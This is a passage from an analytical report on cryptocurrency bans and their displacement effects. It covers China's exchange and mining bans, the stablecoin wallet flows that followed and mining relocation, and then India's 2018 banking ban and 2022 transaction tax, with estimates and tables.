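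Those percentages make the distortion look smaller than it was. If exchanges outside China reported honestly and traded 100 units, the recorded yuan share of 98% means 4,900 units of yuan trading. The estimated real shares of 85% and 50% mean 567 and 100 units. On these estimates, between 88% and 98% of the recorded yuan trading was spurious.

The same arithmetic gives a rough estimate of the real fall. If, as in the table, trading in all other currencies rose by a quarter to 125 units, roughly matching the rise in won and yen, and the yuan's share was then 10%, yuan trading came to about 14 units.

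| Yuan share before the shock | Yuan trading before | Yuan trading after | Fall | Rise elsewhere as a share of the fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 98%, as recorded | 4,900 | 14 | 99.7% | 0.5% |
| 85%, high estimate | 567 | 14 | 98% | 5% |
| 50%, low estimate | 100 | 14 | 86% | 29% |

Even on the low estimate, genuine yuan trading fell by 86%. The end of free trading would by itself have reduced the yuan's share to between 50% and 85%, but the share fell far below that. Some of the remaining fall may be due to the fees, because they also drive away real customers who trade many times a day for tiny profits. For comparison, Borri cites Copestake and colleagues (2023), who found that volumes fell by up to 72% after the most severe regulatory shocks, including this one.

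The last column shows how much the fake trades affect measured displacement. The recorded volumes imply that almost nothing moved to other currencies, while the low estimate implies that the rise elsewhere made up for nearly a third of what China lost. Neither figure is a full displacement ratio, because both leave out Chinese P2P trading and count foreign buyers who had nothing to do with China.

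### Coin offerings in other countries

The ban on coin offerings also had effects abroad, though the best-known study of the ban does not track Chinese projects that moved to other countries. In *Ban, Boom, and Echo!*, Bellavitis, Cumming and Vanacker used the listing site ICObench to count offerings in up to 108 countries between mid-2015 and autumn 2019. Their final sample of 3,838 offerings excludes China and South Korea, which imposed its own ban on September 29, 2017.

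They estimate that the two bans raised the number of offerings in other countries by 83% in the following quarter. The number of low-quality offerings, which ICObench's reviewers rated 2 or less out of 5, rose by 133%. The total amount raised did not increase at first, so investors evidently did not move as quickly as founders. After the initial rush, the number of offerings fell by 21% a quarter and the number of low-rated ones by 45%. The number of highly rated offerings did not decline significantly.

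Bellavitis and colleagues attribute the rush to fear of regulation. Founders in other countries expected their governments to follow China and South Korea, so those with plans under way sold their tokens while they still could. Weak and fraudulent projects could rush more easily because they had little to prepare. Later, the bans made coin offerings look less respectable to founders and investors everywhere.

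This explanation could hold even if no Chinese project moved. A Chinese team that registered its offering in Singapore would probably appear in the data as Singaporean. Leaving out the location would have suited a team with reason to hide where it worked, but the study drops offerings without one. The 83% therefore includes both Chinese projects that moved and foreign projects that came forward early, in unknown proportions.

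The estimate also lacks a comparison group. The bans affected every country in the sample at the same time, so the study can only compare the quarters after September 2017 with the earlier trend. That trend was already steep, at an estimated 130% growth a quarter, and the end of 2017 was the height of a worldwide bitcoin boom. Bellavitis and colleagues adjust for bitcoin's price, internet searches and news coverage, which helps, but it is hard to remove the effects of a speculative boom with a few control variables.

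### Chinese users after the exchanges closed

Chinese users appear to have kept trading after the yuan nearly disappeared from the exchanges. In April 2019, a year and a half after the closure order, East Asia accounted for 31% of the world's cryptocurrency transactions by Chainalysis's count, more than any other region, and China was its biggest market. Forkast's *East Asia falls from 1st to 4th place* (2021) reports that the share had dropped to 14% by June 2021. The drop came before the September 2021 notice but after a crackdown in May. Because the figure is a share, it also reflects growth in other regions.

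The evidence from the next two years is contradictory and does not reliably show what the 2021 notice did. Forkast's *Asia dominates Chainalysis' 2022 crypto adoption index, China returns to top 10* (2022) reports that China was back in the top ten of Chainalysis's index of cryptocurrency use, after dropping out in 2021. A year later, Fortune listed China among the countries where use had fallen most since early 2022. The 2023 index relied on web traffic, which is a poor measure of use in a country where people use VPNs.

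### The $104 billion in personal wallets

In October 2026, Chainalysis published much larger figures, putting mainland China's cryptocurrency economy at $176 billion or more. Domestic P2P transfers made up 59.1% of that, or $104 billion. International Business Times' *China's Crypto Ban Pushed $104 Billion in Stablecoin Payments Outside Regulated Firms* (2026) gives the same amount, $104.1 billion, for stablecoins that moved through Chinese self-custodied wallets from July 2025 to June 2026, so the two figures appear to describe the same transfers. In the second quarter of 2026, 43 times as many wallets sent stablecoins this way as in the first three months of 2024, which works out to average growth of about 52% a quarter.

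The money moved in 18.1 million transfers, averaging about $5,750 each. That is nearly 40 times the average P2P trade in the data of Graf von Luckner and colleagues. Either most of these transfers were not from small savers buying a few dollars at a time, or some very large transfers raised the average. The wallets held only about $3.1 billion at any one time, so their contents turned over about 34 times a year, or once every 11 days. People saving in dollars would hold them for longer. The pattern fits traders paying suppliers, dealers passing coins to customers, or criminals moving money, but the totals alone cannot distinguish these uses.

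Crime could account for a noticeable part of the mainland wallets' $104 billion. Chainalysis estimated that Chinese-language money-laundering networks handled $16.1 billion in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chinese Money Laundering Groups Drive Crypto Crime* (2026). That would be about 15% of the total if all of it had passed through those wallets. But "Chinese-language" doesn't mean the operators live in mainland China, and many of their wallets may be elsewhere.

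### How a wallet becomes Chinese

A self-custodied wallet does not record its owner's home address or nationality, and it has no website, so the web-traffic method cannot locate it. Analysts are left with indirect clues like those in Reuter's model, which often failed to identify even the right world region. Identifying the right country is harder because China shares its time zone with Hong Kong, Taiwan, Singapore and the Philippines, and traders in all of them use some of the same exchanges.

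Researchers have trouble even with simpler questions about where stablecoins are. Ahmed and Bhattacharya (2026), in *Mapping Stablecoin Supply*, tried to sort the coins by the kind of service that holds them, such as an exchange or a lending program, rather than by country, and could not attribute half of the supply to any service. They also found that exchanges held about 70% of the Tether on the Ethereum blockchain but less than 5% of the Tether on Tron, another large blockchain. An estimate for China could therefore change a good deal depending on which blockchains it covers.

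Chainalysis sells tracing software and data to governments, banks and cryptocurrency companies. It benefits when a large economy has no regulated firms, especially when, as International Business Times emphasizes, American and European companies must now check their Chinese partners' wallets themselves. This commercial interest doesn't make its figure wrong, and the firm would lose customers through careless attribution because investigators use its data in criminal cases. Still, a second estimate from a source without a commercial interest would be useful.

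If Reuter's estimate of $153 billion in stablecoin flows for 2024 is even roughly right, Chinese users were already moving large sums when the 43-fold growth began. Part of that growth could then reflect users moving from foreign exchanges to personal wallets, or Chainalysis getting better at recognizing Chinese wallets. The number of wallets is also a poor guide to the number of people, because anyone can create a new wallet in seconds for free.

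### Why the growth came so late

The dates do not fit a simple version of the claim in International Business Times' headline that the ban "pushed" the payments out of regulated firms. Domestic exchanges closed in 2017 and the last legal services ended in 2021, so customers who lost them should have moved to personal wallets by 2022. The recorded surge began more than two years after the last legal services ended, so something else must have changed in the meantime.

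Stablecoins are one likely cause. The supply of dollar stablecoins had reached $300 billion by August 2026, according to Ahmed and Bhattacharya, and a coin becomes more useful for paying invoices as more foreign companies accept it. Liao and Xia (2026), in *中国境内虚拟货币监管新规 42 号文的解读与思考*, a commentary on the new notice, write that speculation inside China also heated up again from 2025, and that some promoters used tokenized assets to attract buyers.

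The ban affected where stablecoin use grew more than when it grew. When Chinese businesses began to want stablecoins, they had no licensed exchange to buy them from, so the growth took place in personal wallets. In Hong Kong, which licenses cryptocurrency firms, Chainalysis found that money went through the licensed firms, with a net $17.4 billion coming into the city by mid-2026. Hong Kong is an imperfect comparison because it is a financial center and money can move freely in and out. Still, it supports the view that similar demand would have been far easier to monitor on the mainland if licensed firms had existed there.

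### Capital controls

China limits how much money people may take out of the country, and bitcoin offers a way around those limits. Kaiser and colleagues describe it as a popular vehicle for capital flight. The controls give people a lasting reason to want cryptocurrency, much as the dollar shortage did in Nigeria, and banning exchanges does not remove that reason. This can explain why P2P prices rose in 2017 when the exchanges came under pressure. But the controls were in force long before 2024, so they cannot explain the timing of the later surge on their own.

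It is also unclear how much of the $104 billion is related to capital flight. Domestic transfers do not take money out of China. A person can get out of the yuan without sending anything abroad by swapping it for a dollar stablecoin, but the small balances suggest that few owners of these wallets hold stablecoins for long. They may pass the coins to someone who sends them to a foreign exchange. Those flows would be in the other $72 billion of Chainalysis's total, if they appear at all. The work of Cerutti and colleagues suggests that wallet data may also miss this use.

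So capital controls probably account for some steady demand, with trade payments, speculation and crime adding to it in proportions that nobody has measured.

### Prosecutions and official acknowledgment

The authorities have treated the remaining trade as a matter for the criminal courts as well as financial regulators. The People's Bank of China's *A Joint Meeting convened to Curb Speculations in Virtual Currency Trading* lists the supreme court, the country's top prosecution office and the agency that enforces currency controls among the participants. Caixin Global (2026), in a timeline it labels as AI-generated, describes one large case from June 2025. A platform known as DGCX allegedly used the stablecoin Tether in an illegal fundraising scheme and defrauded about two million investors of 13 billion yuan ($1.9 billion), an average of about $950 each.

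The DGCX case concerns alleged fraud, which would be a crime with or without a cryptocurrency ban, so it shows little about the risk an ordinary buyer faces. But it does show that a scheme built on Tether could reach large numbers of people almost four years after the government outlawed every business that might have sold them the coin.

Chinese officials have come close to admitting that trading continued. When they announced the February 2026 notice, they warned that speculation in virtual currencies and tokenized assets had "recently disrupted economic and financial order" and endangered people's property, according to *China tightens regulation of virtual currencies, real-world asset tokenization*, a report by the state news agency Xinhua. Officials had a reason to stress the problem while presenting new rules, and they gave no estimate of its size. Still, their statement is consistent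 with the account from Chainalysis, which has quite different motives, that activity had recently grown.

### What the bans achieved

The ban succeeded most clearly in ending the open yuan market. China had dominated recorded bitcoin trading, but by 2018 its exchanges had less than 1% of world trading, a huge fall even after a generous allowance for fake trades. Seikku and Sifat compared 19 countries in *Bitcoin bans & regulatory segmentation in digitally native asset markets* and also found that China had partly separated its market from the rest of the world.

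The bans probably kept many ordinary people out as well. According to IFLR's *China's cryptocurrency regulations will propel similar regulations globally*, one of the government's aims was to cut the flow of money from inexperienced investors to foreign exchanges. Officials feared that angry investors would riot when a bubble burst, and they had earlier cracked down on speculation in garlic and tea for the same reason. The $3.1 billion in Chinese personal wallets is about 1% of the world's dollar stablecoins, or roughly $2 per inhabitant. True holdings are larger, because this figure excludes bitcoin and anything held on foreign exchanges, but it does not suggest a mass investment craze.

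The government lost information as a result. Before 2017, the exchanges had to identify their customers by law, and officials could inspect their books. No one is legally required to identify the people behind the $104 billion in wallet transfers. The police can still follow the yuan that buyers pay, since the state controls most banks, but the bank records have the same gap as those in Nigeria.

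## Banning the machines: Bitcoin mining in China

China's 2021 crackdown also outlawed Bitcoin mining. Mining should have been easier to stop than trading, because an industrial mine is hard to hide and depends on specialized machines. Before the ban, about 90% of China's mining was in four provinces, Xinjiang, Sichuan, Yunnan and Inner Mongolia, according to *The Challenge of Regulating Dirty New Industries* (George, Han and Salvo, 2026). The two obvious ways to enforce the ban were through the power companies that supplied the mines and through the machine manufacturers, nearly all of which were Chinese. In 2021 the authorities relied mainly on the power companies.

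Bitcoin mining machines are of little use for anything else, so owners who lost their power supply could ship them abroad, hide them or write them off. Many owners already had practice moving them. *New data reveals timeline of China's bitcoin mining exodus* (Rauchs, 2021) describes how miners moved each year from coal-powered Xinjiang to Sichuan for cheap hydropower during the rainy season. In 2020, Sichuan's share of Chinese mining rose from 15% to 61% in one season.

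### The shutdown

On May 21, 2021, a committee of China's State Council, or cabinet, promised to crack down on Bitcoin mining and trading. The provinces then issued their own orders. Inner Mongolia published its measures on May 25, and in June Xinjiang told mines at industrial plants to close and Yunnan threatened to cut off their power. Sichuan followed on June 18, ordering electricity companies to stop supplying miners immediately.

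The world's total hashrate averaged about 149 EH/s in January but fell to 57.47 EH/s on June 27. Analysts infer this total from how quickly the network solves its puzzles, so it includes miners who disguise their location. Daily figures are noisy because solving a puzzle involves luck, but a drop this large means that most Chinese machines actually stopped, at least briefly.

Total hashrate then recovered quickly, reaching 193.64 EH/s on December 21, almost its level before the ban, and a record 248.11 EH/s in February 2022, according to the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Bitcoin mining* (2022).

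Bitcoin's design encourages this kind of recovery. The network adjusts the difficulty of its puzzle to keep solutions coming at the same rate, and a miner with 1% of the world's hashrate earns about 1% of the new bitcoin. If half the world's machines stop, each remaining machine earns twice as many bitcoin as before. China's ban therefore raised the reward for mining both in Texas and secretly in Sichuan. The South China Morning Post's *China may have massive underground bitcoin mining operations despite ban last year* cites an estimate that each idle machine cost its owner about 170 yuan ($26.70) a day in lost profit.

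### How Cambridge locates miners

Most miners join a pool, which combines their computing power and divides the earnings. A pool's operator can see the internet address of each machine that connects, and the address usually indicates a country. The Cambridge Centre collected country totals from four pools, which together had roughly a third of the world's hashrate, and assumed that miners outside those pools were spread across countries in the same proportions.

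By this method, China's share fell to zero in July and August 2021. In October, Mathis (2021), in *U.S. leapfrogs China to become the world's #1 Bitcoin miner*, reported that the crackdown had "effectively eliminated" mining in China. But later data showed that China had 30.47 EH/s in September, or 22.29% of the world total, second only to the United States. In January 2022 its share was 21.11%.

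The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance doubted that miners could have found or built so many hidden sites within a month. It thought it more likely that many had kept working through the summer behind foreign proxy servers, which made their machines appear to be in other countries. A distant server slows the connection and costs a miner some income, so as the fear of detection faded, miners apparently switched to servers inside China, and their machines reappeared there on the map.

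The published shares and hashrates provide a way to check this explanation. Dividing a country's hashrate by its share gives the world total for that month, and multiplying that total by another country's share gives that country's hashrate. The April row below assumes that the world total was the same as in January 2021.

| Hashrate, EH/s | World | China | United States | Kazakhstan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
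| April 2021 | 149 | 69 | 25 | 12 |
| August 2021 | 121 | 0 | 43 | 22 |
| September 2021 | 137 | 30 | 38 | over 22 |
| January 2022 | 188 | 40 | 71 | 25 |

Between August and September, China's recorded hashrate rose by about 30 EH/s, but the world total rose by only 16. Recorded hashrate outside China must have fallen by about 14 EH/s, including about 5 in the United States, where mining was booming. A change in the recorded location of existing machines explains these figures better than shutdowns do, although some machines may have shut down. Such a change could account for nearly half of China's apparent increase.

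Disguised mining locations also distorted figures outside China. The Cambridge map put 3.06% of the world's mining in Germany and 1.97% in Ireland, although the researchers knew of no significant mines in either country.

### How much Chinese mining fell

China's share of Bitcoin mining fell by more than half, from 46% in April 2021 to 21% in January 2022. Its mining power fell less, by 42%, from about 69 to 40 EH/s, because the world total had grown. The April figure of 69 EH/s is uncertain. If the world total that month was already near 194 EH/s, China had about 89 EH/s and its mining power fell by 56%.

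Some of that decline might have happened anyway. China's share had already dropped from 75.5% in September 2019 to 46% in April 2021. If it had kept falling at the same rate, it would have been about 32% by January 2022, or 60 EH/s. Measured against that trend, the ban removed only a third of Chinese mining.

If the legal mines count as monitored, on the grounds that power companies knew who they were, then all of the monitored mining ended and about 40 EH/s continued in hiding. The displacement ratio is therefore between 44% and 66%, depending on which of the three baselines is used. That is surprisingly high for an activity that needs buildings full of noisy machines.

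Electricity records suggest a much bigger fall. George and colleagues compared monthly electricity use in the four mining provinces with use in the rest of China, before and after May 2021. They adjusted for weather and each province's trend, and checked that differences in COVID-19 restrictions did not explain the result. The ban cut consumption by an average of 1,170 gigawatt-hours (GWh) a month in each mining province, about 5%. The four provinces' combined monthly reduction of 4,679 GWh was 0.59% of China's electricity use.

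That equals a constant 6.4 gigawatts. *What Drives Crypto Mining?*, an IMF working paper by Komaromi, Grinberg and colleagues (2026), assumes that the least efficient class of Bitcoin machines uses 83 joules per trillion guesses. Even if every machine in China had been that inefficient, 6.4 gigawatts would have powered 77 EH/s, about as much as the country's whole Bitcoin industry before the ban. On this evidence, very little mining survived.

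Several explanations could reconcile the two results. Miners in the four provinces also mined other cryptocurrencies, and cooling uses electricity without adding hashrate. Miners who moved to small dams outside the public grid may have kept working without appearing in the electricity records. Others may have moved from the four provinces to the rest of China, which would have raised consumption in the comparison group and made the ban look more effective than it was. The Cambridge figures could also be too high if the participating pools had a disproportionate share of Chinese customers. It is plausible that roughly half of Chinese Bitcoin mining survived, but the electricity data make it hard to be confident that much more did.

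### Relocation abroad

According to the table, US hashrate rose by about 46 EH/s between April 2021 and January 2022, while China's fell by 29 EH/s. Relocated Chinese machines therefore cannot explain all of the US growth. The US share of global hashrate was already rising before the ban, and many of the machines added there were new.

Customs records show the ban's own effect more clearly. George and colleagues compared China's exports of mining equipment with its exports of similar electronics, both to countries with large mining industries and to others. After the ban, equipment exports to the mining countries rose by 30% relative to the comparison goods, mainly because of sales to the United States. US imports of mining machines, from China and elsewhere, rose by 58% relative to similar products. The increase peaked several months after the ban, so growing American demand probably contributed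 more to it than Chinese owners selling idle machines. Much of the industry's activity moved abroad, though not always with the same owners or machines.

Kazakhstan was close to China and had cheap power. Its hashrate peaked at 27.31 EH/s in October 2021, about 15 EH/s more than in April. Power outages followed late that year, and in January 2022 a week-long internet shutdown forced miners offline. Hashrate had slipped to 24.79 EH/s by that month. China had passed part of its electricity problem to a country with a much smaller grid, and Kazakhstan's government then restricted mining too, raising taxes on it and beginning to pursue unregistered operators.

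Surprisingly, Russia didn't gain, and its recorded hashrate fell from 13.56 EH/s in August to 8.74 EH/s in January. The Cambridge Centre suggests that the hostility of Russia's central bank to mining may have deterred investors. Some of the hashrate recorded in August may also have come from miners in China using false addresses.

Nobody has counted the machines that shut down for good. The 29 EH/s that disappeared from China by January includes both these machines and the ones that moved. Owners could also store their machines and wait. Reuters' *Bitcoin mining in China rebounds, defying 2021 ban* describes a miner in Sichuan who quit because of the ban and whose friends later returned to the business.

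### Tracking machines through customs

The Cambridge map ends in January 2022, and the project has since stopped. As a replacement, Komaromi and colleagues use monthly export records from mainland China and Hong Kong, rather than internet addresses, to estimate how much mining hardware each country imported between January 2018 and August 2023. A VPN cannot hide these imports, and countries' shares of them match their shares on the Cambridge map fairly well.

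The measure cannot show how much mining happens in China, because a machine that never leaves the country does not appear in its exports. It also omits trade in second-hand machines, a serious gap after a ban that gave thousands of owners a reason to sell. Some of the customs categories include ordinary computers, so the researchers looked for unusual surges in imports rather than at their level.

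Their results help test claims about relocation. The average price of bitcoin rose from about $10,900 in 2020 to $47,000 in 2021, and the price of mining machines roughly quadrupled. In a statistical model covering 45 countries, the changes in global prices and volatility predict a 0.75 increase in the index of unusual imports, close to the median country's actual increase of 0.76. For a typical country, the boom in bitcoin's price can therefore explain the surge without any effect from China's ban. This finding does not apply to the main destinations individually, and Kazakhstan is not among the 45 countries.

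### Electricity and carbon

Chinese officials said the ban would reduce carbon emissions and free up electricity. But de Vries and colleagues, in a 2022 *Joule* paper cited by the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, found that it worsened Bitcoin's environmental footprint. The carbon intensity of mining, or emissions per unit of electricity, rose when miners lost access to Chinese hydropower.

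George and colleagues nevertheless estimate that the ban reduced total emissions. They ask which power stations ran less after the miners left, rather than which had supplied them. A miner in Sichuan who used hydropower left less of it for other customers, who had to use coal power instead. When mining stopped, fossil-fuel generation in the four provinces fell by about 3,800 GWh a month, while wind and solar output barely changed. Hydropower rose, largely because two huge dams opened in June 2021.

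In the five main US mining states, electricity use rose by 2,078 GWh a month. Old coal plants in these states ran 1.8 hours longer a day, while those elsewhere ran less. George and colleagues calculate that the American increase canceled 31% of the electricity saving and 37% of the reduction in fossil-fuel generation.

Those percentages depend on the choice of model. The 31% comes from a joint analysis of both countries, in which the Chinese saving is larger than in the China-only analysis. If we instead divide the American increase by the China-only saving of 4,679 GWh, the ban lost 44% of its effect. Neither figure counts the extra power used in Kazakhstan. The ban could therefore have reduced total emissions, though by less than the Chinese figures alone imply, even if bitcoin became dirtier per unit of electricity.

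### Cheap power and local governments

Mining in China has grown considerably since 2022. Hashrate Index's *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update* (2025) ranked the country third in October 2025, with 14.1% of global hashrate, or about 145 EH/s. Another data firm, CryptoQuant, told Reuters that the share was 15% to 20%.

The 145 EH/s is about twice the estimated hashrate of China's legal industry in April 2021. Miners did not necessarily use twice as much electricity, because newer machines make many more guesses with the same power. The figure also comes from a different series than the Cambridge estimates. Hashrate Index's *Top 10 Bitcoin Mining Countries of 2026* (2026) says its estimates combine pool data with information on machine sales and on the software that miners install. Luxor, which owns Hashrate Index, sells mining hardware and software, so it has unusually good data and a commercial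 interest in the industry.

Sales by Canaan, the second-largest manufacturer of mining machines, support the view that mining recovered. China provided 2.8% of its revenue in 2022 and 30.3% in 2024. An unnamed source told Reuters that the share exceeded 50% in the second quarter of 2025. Canaan did not confirm that figure, and said that uncertainty over tariffs had hurt its American sales. Lower American sales would raise China's share even if Chinese sales did not grow, but tariffs are unlikely to explain the tenfold increase between 2022 and 2024.

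Miners came back mainly for cheap electricity. Xinjiang produces more power than its lines can carry to the rest of China, and a miner there told Reuters mining was a way to use the excess. A source at a machine maker said some local governments had also overspent on data centers and had computing capacity and electricity to spare. Ordinary data-center chips cannot mine bitcoin profitably, so the surplus probably helped miners by providing buildings and power connections.

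Local officials therefore had reasons to be lenient that the central government did not share. Closing a mine helps meet national climate targets, but the province loses a customer for its surplus power. Sichuan, the last of the four provinces to issue strict orders, was also the only one where George and colleagues found no fall in electricity use. Blockspace's *China BTC miners shut down roughly 1.3 GW in Xinjiang* attributes the surviving pockets of mining to favoritism toward people close to the Communist Party. That would be hard to prove, but it fits the uneven enforcement.

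The surplus electricity sometimes had value even without miners. After the ban, the four provinces increased the electricity they sent to other provinces by an average of 14%, partly because of the new dams. Better transmission lines would give local governments less reason to tolerate mining, and might do more to curb it than another round of inspections.

### Raids and the 2026 notice

In December 2025, inspectors targeted mines in Xinjiang. Jack Jianping Kong, a former co-chair of Canaan, wrote on social media that the world's hashrate had fallen by about 100 EH/s in a day and that at least 400,000 machines had gone offline in China. TheEnergyMag's *Bitcoin Network Shrugs off China Crackdown* (2025) checked the claim against data from individual pools. The biggest drops were at two pools that mainly serve North America, where cold weather had led miners to cut power use. Pools of Chinese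 origin fell by about 100 EH/s in total, but they have customers in many countries, and most recovered within days. One pool remained about 20 EH/s below its earlier level, which TheEnergyMag considers a more realistic measure of the lasting effect in Xinjiang.

*Global Hashrate Heatmap Update* (Philpot, 2026) likewise shows China's hashrate falling from 145 to 125 EH/s around the turn of the year. If these figures are right, the raids stopped about a seventh of Chinese mining. Some operators may have switched off during the inspections and quietly started again, which the pool data would not show. According to TheEnergyMag, the authorities had tolerated mining in remote parts of Xinjiang as long as operators kept a low profile, and boasts on social media may have provoked the raids.

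By mid-2026, China's hashrate had fallen further, to about 115 EH/s. Philpot's third-quarter *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update* (2026) attributes China's decline over the year to enforcement in Xinjiang. But China's hashrate fell by only 8% between the first and third quarters, while the world total fell by 12% because bitcoin's price had dropped, so China's share rose from 11.7% to 12.2%. There is no sign that miners in China did worse than miners elsewhere after the December raids.

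The February 2026 notice that renewed the trading ban also ordered local authorities to find and close existing mines and to block new ones. Liao and Xia list this rule among those carried over from earlier policy. Canaan had told Reuters as recently as November 2025 that selling mining machines was legal in China, but according to MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange, the new notice forbids manufacturers to sell them inside the country. Fakti.bg's *China confirms ban on cryptocurrency transactions and mining* lists production among the banned activities as well. MEXC's narrower account is more likely to be right, because a ban on all production would shut down an export industry that supplies most of the world's miners. Even a well-enforced sales ban would take time to reduce mining, because it would not affect machines already in use.

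## Taxing trades and blocking foreign exchanges: India

Unlike China, which ordered its exchanges and mines to close, India has never outlawed cryptocurrency. It has instead imposed a banking ban, then a heavy tax, then a website block on much the same group of traders.

### The 2018 banking ban

On April 6, 2018, India's central bank, the Reserve Bank of India (RBI), told every bank and payment company it supervised to stop serving anyone who dealt in cryptocurrency. The order covered accounts for exchanges, loans against cryptocurrency, and any transfer of money to buy or sell it. Firms that already had such customers had three months to stop serving them.

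The RBI had warned the public about cryptocurrency three times since 2013. It estimated that 5 million Indians were nonetheless trading 1 billion rupees ($15 million) a day, a figure quoted in *Internet and Mobile Association of India versus Reserve Bank of India* (Ramasubramanian, 2020), the judgment that later struck the order down. Zebpay, one of the largest exchanges, stopped trading in India in September 2018. The exchanges Coindelta and Koinex closed in 2019.

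The order did not expressly forbid P2P trading (Conventus Law, 2020), and some of the surviving exchanges switched to it, using the same kind of escrow as LocalBitcoins. The RBI described this switch in September 2019 but denied that it had forced anyone to deal in cash. The RBI gave no volumes, so there is no basis for a displacement ratio. Some of the new P2P platforms were Indian companies that a court could order to hand over records, which made them easier to investigate than LocalBitcoins.

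### Why the Supreme Court struck it down

The exchanges and their trade association sued, and on March 4, 2020, three Supreme Court judges set the order aside. The judges found it disproportionate to the RBI's concerns (Dewan and Naik, 2020, *Let's Trade Crypto*).

A court testing proportionality asks whether the aim is important enough to justify limiting a right, whether the measure serves that aim, whether a milder measure would have worked, and whether the harm outweighs the benefit. Ramasubramanian quoted this version of the test from a British case about sanctions on an Iranian bank, but declined to go as far as the British majority had. The judges accepted that the RBI had wide powers and could act before any damage occurred, but they expected "at least some semblance of any damage" to the banks it supervised.

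In five years the RBI had not found that any bank had suffered from serving an exchange. It insisted that it had not banned cryptocurrency, and the government had not banned it either, but the RBI's order had cut exchanges off from banking services they could not operate without.

The judges also looked for milder alternatives. The RBI had evidently considered none before it issued the order, and it answered the exchanges' proposals only after the court told it to in August 2019. The proposals included stricter identity checks, minimum capital, insurance and a shared dashboard for the authorities. The RBI rejected them all, and the judges chose not to examine its reasons in detail.

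The judges gave more weight to a government committee that had changed its mind. In an early note, the committee said a ban might be an extreme tool and could make illegal activity harder for the police and regulators to track. In February 2019, it recommended banning the mining, ownership and sale of private cryptocurrencies. In the judges' view, the government could not decide what to do, while the RBI's order had nearly closed a legal business.

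The court had been warned about displacement, but its ruling depended mainly on the lack of harm to banks. Proof that exchanges had damaged a few banks might have saved the order even if all the trade had moved to P2P. Nigeria's central bank later withdrew its own ban, whereas the RBI lost in court and never accepted that its policy had been wrong.

Banks remained cautious. One had frozen 120 million rupees ($1.6 million) belonging to an exchange company. The RBI said it had never asked for the freeze, and the judges had to order the money's release. In May 2021 the RBI told banks to keep checking customers who dealt in cryptocurrency, according to Chambers' *International Fraud and Asset Tracing 2026*. A year later Fortune (2022) reported that banks were refusing to transmit payments to exchanges because they were unsure of the rules.

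### A tax that locks up a trader's money

India's budget of February 1, 2022, introduced three cryptocurrency tax measures, which the Esya Centre (2023), a technology policy think tank in New Delhi, has studied in a series of reports. From April 1, profits were taxable at a flat 30%, and traders could no longer deduct losses. From July 1, Indian exchanges also had to withhold a 1% tax deducted at source (TDS) from the seller on sales above 10,000 rupees (about $125) and pay it to the government.

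The rule on losses can produce a tax bill larger than the profit. Someone who gains 100,000 rupees on bitcoin and loses 90,000 on another coin is 10,000 rupees ahead but owes 30,000 in tax.

The TDS, by contrast, is an advance payment toward the seller's income tax, and the government refunds any excess. But it applies to the full sale price, so a seller whose profit is less than 3.3% of that price pays more in advance than they will owe. The refund comes after the tax year ends. Gautam and Sharma (2024), in *Taxes and Takedowns*, estimate that money withheld in the first month of a tax year is returned after almost 18 months.

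This is a small nuisance for an investor who sells once a year, but a frequent trader has another 1% of the remaining stake locked up with every sale. If the trader sells the whole stake each time and the price doesn't change, 0.99ⁿ of it is left after n sales. After 50 sales, 60.5% is left and about 39% is locked up.

| Sales of the whole stake | Locked up at 1% TDS | At 0.1% | At 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
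| 10 | 10% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 50 | 39% | 5% | 0.5% |
| 100 | 63% | 10% | 1% |
| 200 | 87% | 18% | 2% |

Market makers, who stand ready to buy from and sell to everyone else, can easily make that many sales in a month. Their profit margins are small. If they earn 0.1% per trade, the TDS is ten times their profit on each sale.

Gautam and Sharma calculate that the tax would lock up 90% of a market maker's stake if the whole stake were turned over 100 times in a month. This is too high, because they apply the tax to the original stake every time. Applying it only to what remains gives about 60%, which would still ruin the business.

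When market makers leave, the remaining traders get worse prices. Gautam and Sharma found that the average gap between buying and selling prices was about 2% on three Indian exchanges and 0.09% on nine foreign ones. Even occasional traders therefore had a reason to use foreign exchanges that had little to do with tax evasion.

Trading remained legal, Indian exchanges stayed open, and the tax law gave cryptocurrency its first official definition. Although the tax was not a ban, it is a good test of displacement because it made the monitored channel much more expensive while a close substitute stayed cheap. Indians who traded on foreign exchanges owed the same taxes, but those exchanges hardly ever withheld the TDS. The TDS also gave the tax office a record of sales on Indian exchanges, so the office lost information as well as revenue with each sale that moved abroad.

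### How much of the fall was due to the tax

Trading fell as soon as the TDS began. By July 5, volume on WazirX, then India's biggest exchange, was down 68% (McGregor, 2022, *A new tax in the world's largest crypto market has derailed trading*). Some customers had probably sold in June to avoid the tax, which would exaggerate the drop in the first days, but volumes stayed low for the rest of the year.

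*Virtual Digital Asset Tax Architecture in India* (Gautam, 2022), the Esya Centre's first study, compared three Indian exchanges with three foreign ones between November 2021 and October 2022. It estimated how much more the Indian exchanges lost than the foreign ones after each tax measure. The difference was 15% in February and March, 14% from April to June, and 81% in the four months after the TDS took effect.

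Gautam calculated the 81% in an unusual way, by dividing an estimated loss of $988 million by the $1,221 million of trading that remained. On these figures, trading would have been $2,209 million without the tax, so the tax reduced it by 45%. The table labels the loss as that of the sampled exchanges, which had two-thirds of the Indian market, while the remaining volume seems to be for the whole market. If so, scaling up the loss to match raises the reduction to 55%.

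The raw fall was much larger. Indian exchanges traded $4.7 billion in January 2022 and $138 million in October, a drop of 97%. Researchers at NALSAR, a law university in Hyderabad, also found a 97% fall. These before-and-after figures also reflect the worldwide crash of 2022, when prices collapsed and several large cryptocurrency firms failed. Blockworks warned at the time that the tax could not explain the whole drop.

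Trading on the foreign exchanges in the same study fell 36% between January and October. Gautam subtracts this from the 97% fall in Indian trading and attributes the remaining 61 percentage points to Indian conditions, which understates the difference. If Indian trading had also fallen 36%, it would have been about $3 billion in October. The actual figure was 95% lower.

A later dataset helps separate the effect of the TDS from that of the earlier measures. Gautam and Sharma give typical volumes for three Indian and nine global exchanges over seven periods. In the table, volumes for both groups start at 100, and the last column shows how the Indian exchanges did relative to the global ones.

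| Period | Global volume | Indian volume | Indian relative to global |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late December 2021 and January 2022 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| February and March 2022, after the budget | 63 | 110 | 175 |
| April to June 2022, 30% tax in force | 26 | 35 | 137 |
| July 2022 to January 2023, TDS in force | 21 | 8 | 38 |
| February to late December 2023 | 9 | 5 | 52 |
| December 28, 2023, to January 11, 2024, block announced | 20 | 11 | 58 |
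| January 12 to March 18, 2024, block in force | 17 | 12 | 71 |

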